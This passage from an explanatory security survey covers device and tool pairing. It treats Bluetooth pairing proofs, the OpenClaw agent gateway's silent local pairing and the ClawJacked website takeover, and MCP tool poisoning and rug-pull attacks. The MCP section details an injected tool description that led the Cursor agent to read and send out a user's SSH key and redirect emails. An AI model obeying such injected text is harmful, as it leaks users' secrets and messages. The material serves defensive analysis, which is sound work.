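which is a code that only a holder of the account key $ak$ can compute. If the code is correct, both sides derive $K$ as before but put $H(ak \parallel c)$, a hash of the account key and the challenge, in place of $I$. The session key therefore depends either on pairing mode or on proof of ownership.

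### What the proof covers

The researchers evaluate IntentPair only with a mathematical proof, without building a working version or measuring pairing times. The proof bounds an attacker's chance of success by the chances of breaking each standard component, plus $q^2/2^\lambda$ for the risk that a random number repeats. Here $q$ is the number of sessions and $\lambda$ is the length of the random numbers in bits. With 128-bit numbers and a billion sessions, $q^2/2^\lambda$ is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$.

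The proof assumes the attacker doesn't know $I$, but the headphones broadcast it. While they are in pairing mode, Charlie can read $I$, generate his own key pair and compute $K$ like any other new phone. This is hard to avoid in a system that has to accept unfamiliar phones, but it means IntentPair doesn't protect against a stranger who is in range during pairing mode.

Outside pairing mode the design holds up better, though it still depends on the firmware. If a maker forgets to generate $I$, no new phone can pair, and the first tester will notice. If the firmware stops broadcasting an old $I$ but fails to erase it, Charlie still doesn't know it. A more dangerous mistake would be to let the key derivation run without $I$. HKDF allows this and fills the gap with zeros, and Charlie can do the same. Ordinary pairing tests wouldn't reveal that error, so a laboratory would still have to send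 a forbidden request.

The researchers say that IntentPair is compatible with existing messages and that makers could introduce it gradually. It is hard to see how this would work with older phones, which wouldn't include $I$ in the calculation. An updated accessory would have to reject them or keep supporting the old method, with its fallible check. Today's encrypted request is also a single 16-byte block, with no room for the tag in step 4. Google's published specification still describes the original key derivation without $I$.

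IntentPair also treats pairing mode as proof of the owner's intent. Headphones that enter pairing mode automatically, like those in the Stealtooth tests, would generate $I$ without her involvement. And if a stranger wrote an account key to the headphones before the update, that key would still count as proof of ownership unless the update deleted it. The researchers therefore recommend both updating and resetting potentially affected accessories. The update should come first, because headphones that are reset but not updated will still accept a stranger's key.

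## OpenClaw: an agent that pairs silently with local devices

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. It connects to their messaging apps, calendars, files and development tools, and it can send messages and run commands by itself. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in January 2026, and by late February it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub. The project's guide to connecting devices, *Node pairing*, has a section headed "Silent local pairing". This means that a new device joins without anyone seeing a prompt, much as it does with headphones.

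The gateway, OpenClaw's central program, runs the chat sessions and stores the keys for AI services and messaging accounts. Everything else connects to it. On a regular installation it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, though the ready-made container images accept them from outside by default.

A device can join the gateway as a node, an operator or both. A node provides functions to the agent, such as a phone's camera and contacts or the command line of a second computer. An operator can read chats and send the agent instructions, and it can change the gateway's settings if it has administrator permission.

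A stranger's device is most dangerous as an operator, because it can direct the owner's agent. As a node, it mostly receives commands, but it can send the agent false results and see whatever the agent sends it. Messages from a node can also start the agent on a task. Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has given the agent fewer tools for these tasks, so that a node can't use such a task to reach the gateway's own machine.

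The stakes are high in either role because the agent can by default run commands on the gateway's machine and on nodes without asking for approval, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. The project describes this default as an intentional choice for a single trusted user.

### How a website could take over the agent

In February 2026 the security company Oasis Security disclosed a way for a website to take control of an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's computer. The flaw's nickname is ClawJacked, and its official record is NVD's *CVE-2026-32025*. It combined three assumptions, each of which made some sense alone:

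1. **Only web clients need a check on where they come from.** Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, the type of connection the gateway uses. The browser names the site that opened the connection and leaves the server to check it. The gateway checked only its own web interfaces, because its command-line tool and apps don't run in a browser. But each client stated its own type, so a web page could claim to be something else.
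2. **Nobody guesses passwords from the same machine.** The gateway allowed ten attempts a minute and locked out anyone who exceeded that for five minutes. Local connections were exempt.
3. **A new device on the same machine belongs to the owner.** The gateway approved it without a prompt.

Without a limit on guesses, an ordinary password gave almost no protection. The Oasis researchers made more than 300 guesses a second from a browser, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. At ten guesses a minute, the same list would take almost 17 hours, and the visitor would have to keep the page open throughout.

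In *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, Luz (2026) describes a demonstration of the full attack, in which a page on an unrelated website guessed the password, registered as a trusted device and exchanged messages with the agent while the user saw nothing unusual. The attacker could also read logs and settings, list the paired devices, and tell the agent to search the owner's Slack messages for access keys or run commands on a node. Luz considers that a developer with typical connections would in effect lose control of the whole workstation.

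The project's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), is more cautious, stating that the attack worked only if the owner had chosen password login and a guessable password. Owners who logged in with a token, a long random string, were in much less danger. The two accounts are compatible because the conditions were common enough to matter and the damage was severe where they applied.

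The attacker still had to guess the password, but silent pairing then let an unfamiliar device connect without giving the owner a chance to refuse it. Even a required approval would have been unreliable protection at the time. GitLab's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes a separate flaw, present from version 2026.2.22 until the fix, that let a client with the shared secret claim administrator permission before anyone had approved its pairing.

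The developers released a fix for ClawJacked, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of every direct browser connection, limits password guesses from all browsers, including local ones, and no longer pairs silently with browser clients outside its own web interfaces. Attackers could still get around the limit on guesses with fake device tokens until version 2026.3.31, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41333*. The ClawJacked advisory lists no step that removes devices paired before the update, so a worried owner should also check the list of paired devices, as with headphones that had stored a stranger's account key.

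### Two meanings of "local"

Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, traces the flaw to two conflicting definitions of where a connection comes from. In web security, a page's origin is the site that served it, while on the network, a connection's origin is the machine that opened it. A hostile page in the owner's browser is therefore foreign by the first definition but local by the second, and the gateway used the second to decide whether to ask the owner.

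The gateway recognised a local connection by its loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. Unlike Charlie, who had to copy the laptop's address in the Stealtooth attack, the web page didn't have to fake anything, because its connection started on the owner's machine. The gateway could tell from the address that the connection came from that machine, but not who had written the program that opened it.

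Browser makers could have closed part of this gap. In early 2026, Safari blocked such connections from secure web pages, while Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations allowed them without a prompt. Chrome had recently begun asking users before a public page could contact local addresses, but the prompt didn't yet cover WebSockets.

### Separate approval for the device and its functions

By November 2026 OpenClaw had a more careful design for pairing. Each device normally has a key pair, and its identity is a fingerprint of the public key. On every connection, the device signs a new number from the gateway, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier connection. After pairing, the gateway issues a token tied to that device and its role, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*.

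For a node, pairing is only the first of two approvals. Suppose the owner wants the agent to use a second computer, and none of the automatic routes apply:

1. The computer asks to pair. The owner has five minutes to approve the request before it expires.
2. Once paired, the computer declares what it can do, for instance take pictures, list folders and run commands. This creates a second request, which doesn't expire with time.
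3. Until someone approves the second request, the gateway won't use any of those functions.
4. An approved function must still be allowed by the gateway's general policy on commands. Running a program must also comply with rules stored on the second computer.

Approving the riskier functions, including running commands and listing folders, requires administrator permission. Version 2026.3.31 made the second approval compulsory. Before that, pairing alone made a node's commands available, much as pairing alone opened the microphone in the WhisperPair tests.

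This design checks who holds a key separately from what they may do. The last layer, a node's own rules, is weak unless the owner changes it, because by default it allows every command without approval.

When a node adds functions after an update or asks for more than before, the gateway keeps the functions it already approved and withholds the new ones until someone approves them. Getting this to work took several attempts. GitLab's *GHSA-5wj5-87vq-39xm* (2026), from April, describes paired nodes that could reconnect with more commands, including the ability to run programs, without a new approval. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-83w9-h5wv-j9xm* (2026) reported that a reconnecting node could still alter the stored pairing data and so affect the approval decision. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw later that year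 and found 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical.

### What OpenClaw still approves silently

For a device on its own machine, the gateway usually grants both approvals without anyone seeing them. By default, it silently pairs with trusted local connections and lets them take on new roles and wider permissions. If the device isn't a browser, the gateway also approves the first set of functions the device declares.

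The definition of "local" is narrower than it was in February. Browsers don't qualify for the silent approval of functions, and they can't use an earlier silent pairing to gain more access. A proxy on the same machine can make an outside request look local, so the gateway requires explicit approval for any request with the headers that proxies add when they forward it. A request through a proxy that adds no such headers would presumably still be approved silently. A program on the same machine counts as remote if it connects through the machine's ordinary network address.

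An owner can turn silent local pairing off by setting `autoApproveLocal` to `false`. New devices, new roles, wider permissions and first sets of functions then need a decision even when the connection is local. The gateway still approves routine changes automatically, such as a new operating system version number. If the owner turns silent approval back on, the gateway may approve a first set of functions that the owner had rejected once the node reconnects.

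The gateway records how each device was approved. It labels silent local approvals "silent", approvals by network address "trusted-cidr" and approvals by SSH "ssh-verified". The Bluetooth SIG similarly advises developers to keep track of how they obtained each key. OpenClaw uses the labels partly to clean up its device list. Some programs run in temporary containers and create a new key each time, so every run adds another device to the list. When a new local device pairs silently, the gateway removes older silent entries that have the same client details and aren't connected. It never automatically removes devices that a person approved.

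OpenClaw has been less consistent about requests for wider permissions. An early-2026 change-log entry, *fix(gateway): auto-approve loopback scope upgrades*, records that the developers approved such requests automatically to stop local programs from disconnecting. In March the project classed similar behaviour as a vulnerability. According to OSV's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8*, a local device with read-only permission could reconnect, silently become an administrator, and then run code on a node. Version 2026.3.25 blocked this, and OpenClaw's mid-2026 guide, *Pairing*, states that a paired device does not get broader access silently.

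The November documentation again lists wider permissions for trusted local connections as something approved silently. Another passage on the same page requires explicit approval for wider permissions, but it covers reconnections where only details such as the device's name have changed. The developers may have restored the old behaviour with better checks on what counts as trusted. An owner who relied on the mid-2026 assurance would still have reason to turn off silent approval.

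### Checking a node over SSH

A second computer on the home network doesn't count as local, so the gateway can't pair with it under the local rule. OpenClaw can instead pair with it automatically by checking its key over SSH, a method that is also on by default.

Suppose the gateway runs on the owner's laptop and she starts the node software on her desktop computer. The pairing then goes like this:

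1. The desktop connects to the gateway and asks to pair as a node. The request contains its device identity and public key.
2. The gateway checks that the request qualifies. It must come directly from a private address, the kind that home and office networks use, unless the owner has listed other addresses. The device must be new and may ask only to be a node, without operator permissions. Browsers never qualify.
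3. The gateway logs in over SSH to the address the request came from. It uses a login that needs no typing, and it gives up unless it already trusts the desktop's SSH host key.
4. Through that login, it runs a command on the desktop that prints the node's identity and public key.
5. The gateway compares both with the request. If they match exactly, it checks its current settings once more, pairs with the desktop and approves its first set of functions. If anything fails, the request waits for a person.

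This is out-of-band verification without a person. As in Bluetooth's Out of Band model, nobody has to read digits from a screen, so the gateway can compare the whole key. Unlike Bluetooth users, the gateway can start the check after it receives the request.

If Charlie is on the same network and sends a request from his own laptop, the gateway tries to log in to that laptop, doesn't recognise its host key and stops. The same happens if he takes over the desktop's network address. If he has an ordinary account on the desktop, the gateway logs in to the owner's account and doesn't find his key there. If he intercepts the desktop's request and substitutes his own public key, the SSH login returns the desktop's real public key, which doesn't match his.

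This check can't be more secure than the first contact that established SSH trust. The gateway trusts the desktop's host key because someone accepted it earlier, perhaps by typing "yes" without looking, as Ylonen says most users do. If Charlie intercepted that first login and got the owner to accept his host key, he could later answer the gateway's query with any public key. SSH-verified pairing still saves the owner from making a second unchecked decision.

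Malware in the owner's account on the desktop would also pass. It could relay a connection from Charlie's computer and print Charlie's key when the gateway requested the desktop's. This would be the misbinding problem again, with the false answer coming from a program instead of a screen.

The SSH check also verifies only the node, not whether the node has reached the right gateway. This matters because the node will run the gateway's commands. OpenClaw lets a client store a fingerprint of the gateway's certificate and require a match on later connections, but the SSH check doesn't set this up.

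#### Why a matching key also brings permission

When the keys match, the gateway approves the node's first functions in the same step, although a key match does not normally establish permission. OpenClaw's reason is that the match already shows that the node runs under the owner's account on a machine she controls, and a manual approval would establish nothing more.

A better argument for silent pairing is that a gateway that can log in to the desktop as its owner can already run commands there, so approving the same ability through the node software adds little. SSH access alone may not provide some functions, such as the camera, but the operating system's own permissions still apply to those. However, an owner who sets up automatic SSH access just to avoid a pairing prompt has given the gateway more power than approving the prompt would have.

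The owner's intention is harder to establish. Someone must have started the node software in her account and pointed it at this gateway, which is decent evidence that she wants the connection. But an agent with permission to use SSH could install and start the node software on another of her machines, and the check would succeed because the machine is hers. She might find out only by looking at the list of devices.

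### Setup links, QR codes and network addresses

With a setup link, the owner carries the information between the two machines herself. She creates the link on the gateway's control page and pastes it into a command on the new computer. The link contains the gateway's address and a single-use token that expires after ten minutes. If the gateway provides its own encryption certificate directly, the link also contains the certificate's fingerprint, so the node can check that it has reached the right gateway.

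In the other direction, the gateway verifies only that the new device has the token. If Charlie gets the link and uses it first, the gateway will accept his computer as readily as hers. A one-way NFC tag has the same weakness, although a token that expires in ten minutes is much safer than a number printed on a box. OpenClaw advises owners to treat a setup code like a password.

A link from an administrator also approves the new node's first functions, including running commands. Cancelling the link later doesn't remove the device, because by then the device has its own credential.

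A phone can scan a similar code as a QR image. The official iPhone and Android apps then connect without another prompt if their details match the code, while other apps may have to wait for approval. According to OpenClaw's *QR*, the phone becomes both a node and an operator, with administrator permission by default. Under the mid-2026 guide, phones that joined by code did not get that permission.

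Phones on an unencrypted local connection still don't get administrator permission, because someone listening could copy the token and use it before the phone does. But the reduced access still allows sending messages to the agent, and a stranger who can do that can cause a lot of harm if the agent runs commands without asking. An encrypted connection prevents the eavesdropping and removes the restriction.

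OpenClaw is also testing a pairing method in which a person compares a six-digit code. The owner of an identity in OpenClaw ID, the project's identity system, sends an invitation to a new node, compares the code, and approves a signed description of the node's name, platform and functions. This lets the gateway pair with the node once. If the owner later removes the pairing, further requests with the same key need manual approval.

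Network location is much weaker evidence. An owner can list addresses from which the gateway will accept new nodes automatically. OpenClaw's example, 192.168.1.0/24, covers 256 addresses and would include every device on many home networks, even a visitor's laptop. The option is off by default and pairs only the device, so someone still has to approve the device's functions. These limits are sensible because an address shows where a device is connected but doesn't identify its owner.

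| Route | What the gateway learns | What the owner has to rely on | First functions approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent local pairing | The connection started on its own machine | Every program treated as local acts for her | Yes, except for browsers |
| SSH check | The key is in an account it can log in to | The SSH host key is genuine and the machine is free of malware | Yes |
| Setup link | The device has a recent secret | Nobody else used the link first | Yes |
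| OpenClaw ID invitation | She compared a code and approved a description | She compared them carefully | Yes, within the description |
| Listed network address | The request came from that address | Every device at those addresses is welcome | No |

The SSH check gives the best evidence of identity without interrupting anyone. A setup link gives better evidence that the owner intended to pair, because the owner has to create it and use it within ten minutes. Silent local pairing is the most convenient method and depends most heavily on how "local" is defined.

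### Same machine, same user

The project defends silent local pairing on the grounds that a program run by the same user on the same machine is already trusted. Such a program can read the gateway's secret token and change its settings, so a pairing prompt wouldn't stop it. OpenClaw treats connections through an SSH tunnel the same way, since someone who can log in can normally read the same files.

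This is right for ordinary malware in the owner's account, because a hostile program that can edit the gateway's database doesn't need approval. Prompts would also burden people who run programs in temporary containers. Each run creates a new device to approve, so these owners would soon approve requests by reflex.

But the argument holds only if every local connection comes from something that can read the owner's files. A web page can't read them, yet in February the gateway trusted the page as if it had access to the owner's account, when it had only guessed a password. OpenClaw has since excluded browsers, but an app that the operating system confines to its own folder might also be able to connect to the gateway without being able to read the gateway's token.

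The risk of silent pairing therefore depends heavily on the type of login secret. If the gateway requires a long random token stored in the owner's files, a program that presents it has probably read those files or received the token from someone who could, so silent approval adds little risk. A short password is much weaker evidence of such access, because programs can guess it and people reuse passwords. A token is the safer choice for an owner who wants to keep silent pairing.

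The argument also fails on shared computers, for a different reason. All accounts on a Mac use the same loopback address, so the gateway treats a program run by the owner's flatmate as local, just like her own. The flatmate may not be able to read her files, but if he knows the gateway's password, he can pair a device without her seeing a request. Some SSH keys create the same problem, because they let a person forward a connection, which the gateway also treats as local, but not log in and read anything.

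OpenClaw acknowledges both cases and notes that owners can turn off silent approval. It supports one gateway for one person or for a team whose members trust each other, and it tells people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate machines. This boundary is clear for a company with an administrator but less useful in a household, where the person who needs to change the setting must first know that different accounts share a local address.

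A better default for shared machines would be for the gateway to ask the owner when a local connection comes from a different account than its own. Operating systems can usually identify that account. This check would catch the flatmate's program without adding prompts for the owner's tools. It wouldn't have caught the web page in February, which was running in the owner's browser under her own account.

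## MCP tool servers: approved once, changed later

When a paired device adds functions, OpenClaw's gateway withholds them until someone approves them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the equivalent decision about tool servers to each client program. After an owner approves a server on Monday, it may send different tool definitions on Friday, from the same address and with a valid certificate. How clients handle this affects a lot of software. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds probably account for many of these.

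### From connection to tool call

When an owner connects her agent to a booking service, the client has two chances to ask for her approval:

1. She enters the server's web address in the client's settings. For a server that runs on her own computer, she enters the command that starts it.
2. The client may ask her to approve the server.
3. The client requests the list of tools. The server returns the definitions and a period, for instance five minutes, during which the client may reuse them.
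4. The client puts the definitions into the text that the model reads, next to the owner's request.
5. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs. The client may ask the owner to approve the call.
6. The client sends the call, and the model reads the result.

Step 4 lets the server's operator influence the model before anyone has called a tool. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) points out that tool definitions and user text look alike inside the model because both arrive as tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. Only the software around the model can keep the two apart.

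The specification recommends the two approval steps but doesn't require them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the client should show which tools the model can use and ask for approval before sensitive operations. In a technical standard, developers may set aside a "should" rule for a good reason, unlike a "must" rule, which is binding.

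The rules on changed tools are even weaker. A server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have asked for them. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again. No rule requires or recommends that the client then ask its owner to approve the changed tools. The operator of a hostile server has no reason to send a notice.

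The general principles in the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) sound stricter. Under them, users "must explicitly consent to and understand" all data access and all operations, but the same document states that the protocol can't enforce this.

Logging in doesn't solve this problem either. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and its purpose is to let a client use a restricted server on the owner's behalf. That protects the server from strangers but doesn't show the client whether the tool descriptions are honest. The July revision tightened a related rule. According to the Model Context Protocol change list, client credentials now belong to the login server that issued them, and a client must register again if that login server changes, but a changed tool description triggers no comparable step.

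A stranger can even exploit an old approval. Security guidance for the previous revision, also from Model Context Protocol (2025), describes an MCP server that passes requests to another company's service. The owner once agreed to this on the company's consent page, and her browser still has a cookie that records it. Charlie registers his own client and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the company's login server finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and Charlie receives a code that he can exchange for access in her name. The guidance therefore requires such MCP servers to get separate consent for each client.

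### Tool poisoning

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool description can be an attack by itself. Its *MCP Security Notification* calls this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection, in which someone puts text where a model will read it and follow it as an instruction.

The researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers. In its description, they also instructed the model to read the user's MCP settings file and private SSH key, pass both to the tool in an extra input called "sidenote", and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. When they connected the tool to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent read both files and sent them.

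Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a short summary, and even its expanded view left out the key that the agent was about to send. A careful user had no better chance of noticing the key than the owner in the misbinding attack had of noticing that the number on their laptop came from someone else's pairing.

In a second experiment, the hostile tool redirected emails without running. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent emails and a hostile one with another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all emails to the attacker's address. The agent did so even when the user had named a different recipient. Asking the owner before each call to the hostile server wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent only had to call the trusted one.

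Invariant Labs tested one client, gives no success rate, and sells software that guards against such attacks. Newer models may refuse more of these instructions. The underlying weakness is harder to remove because language models will trust anything that can send them convincing text, as Willison (2025) wrote in an early comment on these attacks.

### Changing the text after approval

An owner who reads every tool description before approving a server would catch a crude poisoned tool. But Invariant Labs pointed out that the server's operator can show her a harmless description and replace it after she approves it. Security researchers call this a rug pull, a term also used for investment frauds in which the promoters disappear with the money.

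*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, recounts a demonstration by Invariant Labs. The researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server sent a harmless instruction at installation, so nothing the user could have read then would have revealed the attack. After its second use, the server switched to a hostile instruction, and the client exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

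### Cursor trusted a name

Cursor also had a fault that arose before it received any tool definitions. A shared project can include a settings file in which each entry has a name and a command that starts an MCP server on the user's computer. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and didn't check whether the command had changed.

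Suppose Charlie can edit the files of a project that he shares with a colleague:

1. He adds an entry whose command only prints a line of text.
2. The colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the entry.
3. Charlie keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives him remote control of the colleague's computer.
4. The colleague's copy of the project updates. Cursor runs the new command without a prompt, and does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

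Anyone can reuse a name, as Charlie did with the laptop's name in the Stealtooth attack. Here he didn't need to imitate another device, because he controlled the entry from the start.

The flaw affected Cursor up to version 1.2.4, and an attacker needed write access to the shared project or to the file on the victim's machine, according to GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Tenable, a security company, rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and says nobody exploited it before it was disclosed. Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues found in testing that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt.

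### Fifteen working versions and one extra line

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send emails through the Postmark mail service. Developers could install it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The agent still received the usual confirmation that the email had been sent.

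Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, by about 300 organisations. It also guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails daily. Koi measured only the download count, so the total could easily be far off.

Koi also describes the package as a trusted part of developers' daily work, and warns that such tools can be legitimate for months before they become malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), however, dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The fifteen good versions therefore spanned only about two days, so the number of versions was weak evidence of a long record. A separate malware entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

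Koi also found that the package's developer had copied the code from Postmark's real repository and published it under the same name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm. The package wasn't in Postmark's documentation, so an out-of-band check there would have exposed it as fake from version 1.0.0, before the code did any harm.

The repaired version of Cursor might not have caught the change. If a settings entry tells the computer to run the newest version of a package, the entry stays the same when a new version arrives. Koi says the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16, so the tool definitions presumably stayed the same too. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but it kept copying emails wherever it was already installed.

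### Comparing a hash with the approved one

Invariant Labs recommends that clients pin tools, which means storing a hash of the version the owner approved and comparing it with the hash of each later version. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes that to ef537f25. Any change to a text alters 60 of the 64 digits on average.

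Suppose the booking service offers a tool called `list_times`, and its operator alters one sentence of the description a week after the owner approves it:

| | At approval | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `list_times` | `list_times` |
| First sentence | Lists free meeting times. | Lists free meeting times. |
| Second sentence | Give the day as a date. | Give the day as a date, followed by the titles of the user's appointments. |
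| Input | One text field, `day` | One text field, `day` |
| SHA-256 hash | $h_0$ | $h_1$, which differs from $h_0$ |

A client that compared only names, or names and input fields, would see no change. With a hash of the whole definition, it works like this:

1. At approval, the client puts the fields in a fixed order and removes the spacing between them, so that the same definition always produces the same bytes. It computes $h_0$ and stores it with the text and the server's address.
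2. Whenever it fetches the list again, it computes the hash of each definition before the model reads any of them.
3. It finds $h_1$ in place of $h_0$, withholds the tool and shows the owner the old and new sentences side by side.
4. If she accepts the change, $h_1$ replaces $h_0$. If she refuses, the tool stays unavailable.

The client has to check the hash before the model reads the tool's definition. In the email experiment, the hostile description influenced the model while it was using a different tool, so checking the hash only when the model called `list_times` would be too late. The client should also treat a newly added tool as a change, because its description can influence how the model uses the others.

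Each approval must also be tied to one server. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and the specification warns that servers' self-reported names may not be unique either. A server may send different tool lists to users with different permissions. A security company scanning the booking service may therefore not see the definitions this owner's agent receives, so her client needs to store its own hashes of them.

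The client can't tell from a mismatch whether the change is hostile. The operator may have corrected a spelling mistake, or may want the appointment titles for an honest reason, such as avoiding clashes. If tools change often, owners may approve changes by reflex here too, but a client can make this prompt more useful than an SSH warning. Most people can't interpret a changed fingerprint, whereas an owner can read a changed sentence and decide whether she wants the service to have her appointment titles.

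Pinning is also a form of trust on first use. If Invariant Labs' adding tool had been poisoned from the beginning, its hash would match at every later check. Someone still has to read the full description before first approving the tool, including the parts that clients such as Cursor hid.

### Binding an agent's access to its tools

A hash stored in the client protects the owner, but a company that lets outside agents use its data can't see what tools those agents have acquired. Zhou's scheme addresses this by tying an agent's credentials to its tools, so that changing the tools invalidates the agent's access. In Zhou's example, an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code later picks up a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. With an ordinary certificate, its key would remain valid, and no service would notice the change.

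The scheme extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use. An agent's certificate contains its public key, the model it runs, its limits, its period of validity and a hash of its tools:

$$H^{cert} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(\{(sid_i, ver_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}))$$

For each of the $n$ tools, $sid_i$ is an identifier, $ver_i$ the version, $h_i$ a hash of the tool and $P_i$ its permissions. "Canonical" means written in a fixed form, as in step 1 of the `list_times` example. The agent's conversations and memories aren't included in the hash, so ordinary use doesn't change the hash.

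When the agent requests access to something, the service makes four checks:

1. **Chain.** Each certificate must have a valid signature from the one above it, up to a root that the service trusts. A person or organisation must stand above the first agent.
2. **Tools.** The service hashes the agent's current tools and compares the result with $H^{cert}$.
3. **Limits.** The request must not be for anything more sensitive than the certificate allows.
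4. **Revocation.** The issuer must not have withdrawn the certificate.

An agent can issue certificates to agents that work for it, but it can't give them wider limits than its own. If a company allows its agent two further levels of delegation, two models and 60 calls a minute, that agent can give a helper at most one further level, the same two models and 60 calls a minute. A hijacked agent therefore can't create a helper with more power than it has.

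Zhou tested the scheme with chains of 5 to 20 agents making real calls to language models. The scheme detected all seven attacks in these runs as they happened, with no false alarms, and added less than 0.02% to the running time. Checking a certificate took 97 microseconds, about 0.01% of a one-second model call. A more private version, which lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing its full list of tools, took 13.8 milliseconds. That is more than 1% of the same call, so the 0.02% figure presumably refers to the basic version.

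These results show that the checks add little overhead and that the software carries them out correctly. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Zhou chose the attacks to match the framework's requirements, and a hash comparison will always catch an altered list of tools. Nine further attacks were automated tests of single components. After three attacks that work through hostile content, including false information in search results, the framework only traced what had happened.

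The scheme also requires human attention, because a person or organisation must authorise a tool again each time it changes. A company can assign this to an administrator, but someone whose personal agent has thirty tools, each updated monthly, would face about one decision a day.

### The NSA's guidance

The NSA's paper covers the same problem for organisations that use MCP. It notes that, even where users approve a server at the start, its abilities or access to data can often change later without a new approval. Users usually aren't told of these changes, so a service that was harmless when they approved it could later reach sensitive resources without any review.

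NSA (2026) was published on 20 May, two months before the current revision of MCP. The revision removed protocol-level sessions, so some of the agency's warnings about stolen sessions are less relevant to new software. The agency's criticism of approvals still applies, because authorisation is still optional and human confirmation is still only recommended.

The agency gives several recommendations that bear on changed servers:

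- Choose projects that someone still maintains, review their code and run servers locally where possible.
- Keep an inventory of all MCP servers and tools, with their versions.
- Be cautious about letting agents find new tools by themselves unless something verifies where the tools come from.
- Run each tool in a sandbox, with access only to the files and networks it needs.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time.
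- Filter outgoing connections, and log every call with its exact inputs.

Code review and a version inventory would have helped most against postmark-mcp, provided the organisation installed only versions it had reviewed. Signed messages wouldn't have helped because the tool itself was malicious, and a signature only shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. A filter on outgoing connections would probably have missed the extra copies too, because the tool sent its emails through Postmark's real service, which the organisation had to allow, and Postmark delivered the copies.

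### Behaviour that a hash can't capture

Whether a client can detect a change depends on where the change takes place:

| What changes | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | WhatsApp demonstration | A hash of the definition |
| Command that starts a server | Cursor | A hash of the settings entry |
| Code of an installed package | postmark-mcp | A fixed version, or a hash of the code |
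| Code on someone else's server | Booking service | No hash that the client can compute |

Suppose the booking service never alters the definition of `list_times`, but its new owners start selling the dates that agents ask about. The web certificate still belongs to the right domain, the login still works and the definition still has the hash $h_0$. The agent's client has no copy of the code that changed, so it can't check it. The server could also return false times or put instructions to the model in its results.

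Zhou's certificates have the same limit. For an open-source tool, $h_i$ is a hash of the source code, so it would have changed with version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public details, which Zhou lists as the name, version and interface. An operator can keep these constant while replacing everything behind them. The list also omits the tool's description, so a poisoned description might leave the hash unchanged unless the interface details include it.

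Zhou's framework does include a separate check on behaviour, which repeats some of an agent's past model calls and compares the answers. An agent that cheats in a share $\epsilon$ of its calls passes $n$ random checks with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Requiring that probability to be at least $\alpha$ gives the bound

$$\epsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

If 100 checks all come back clean and $\alpha$ is 5%, the agent cheats in at most about 3% of its calls. But this works only for calls that someone can repeat, and a booking service's answers are supposed to change from day to day. Models also vary in how consistently they give the same answer, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference across nine of them. Past checks also can't predict what an operator will decide next. For example, postmark-mcp would have passed any number of checks before version 1.0.16.

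The owner can still limit what a changed server could do. If her client sends the booking service only a date, the service's new owners have no other data from her to sell. By contrast, the NSA describes a GitHub server whose users gave tools access to all their repositories, so compromised tools could copy private files into public repositories. Limiting access helps less when a tool needs sensitive data to do its job, as an email tool does. Koi and Postmark therefore told affected users to search their email logs for signs that messages had been copied. Those logs can reveal what a malicious tool did if a separate system keeps them.

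## Agents that meet unknown services and peers

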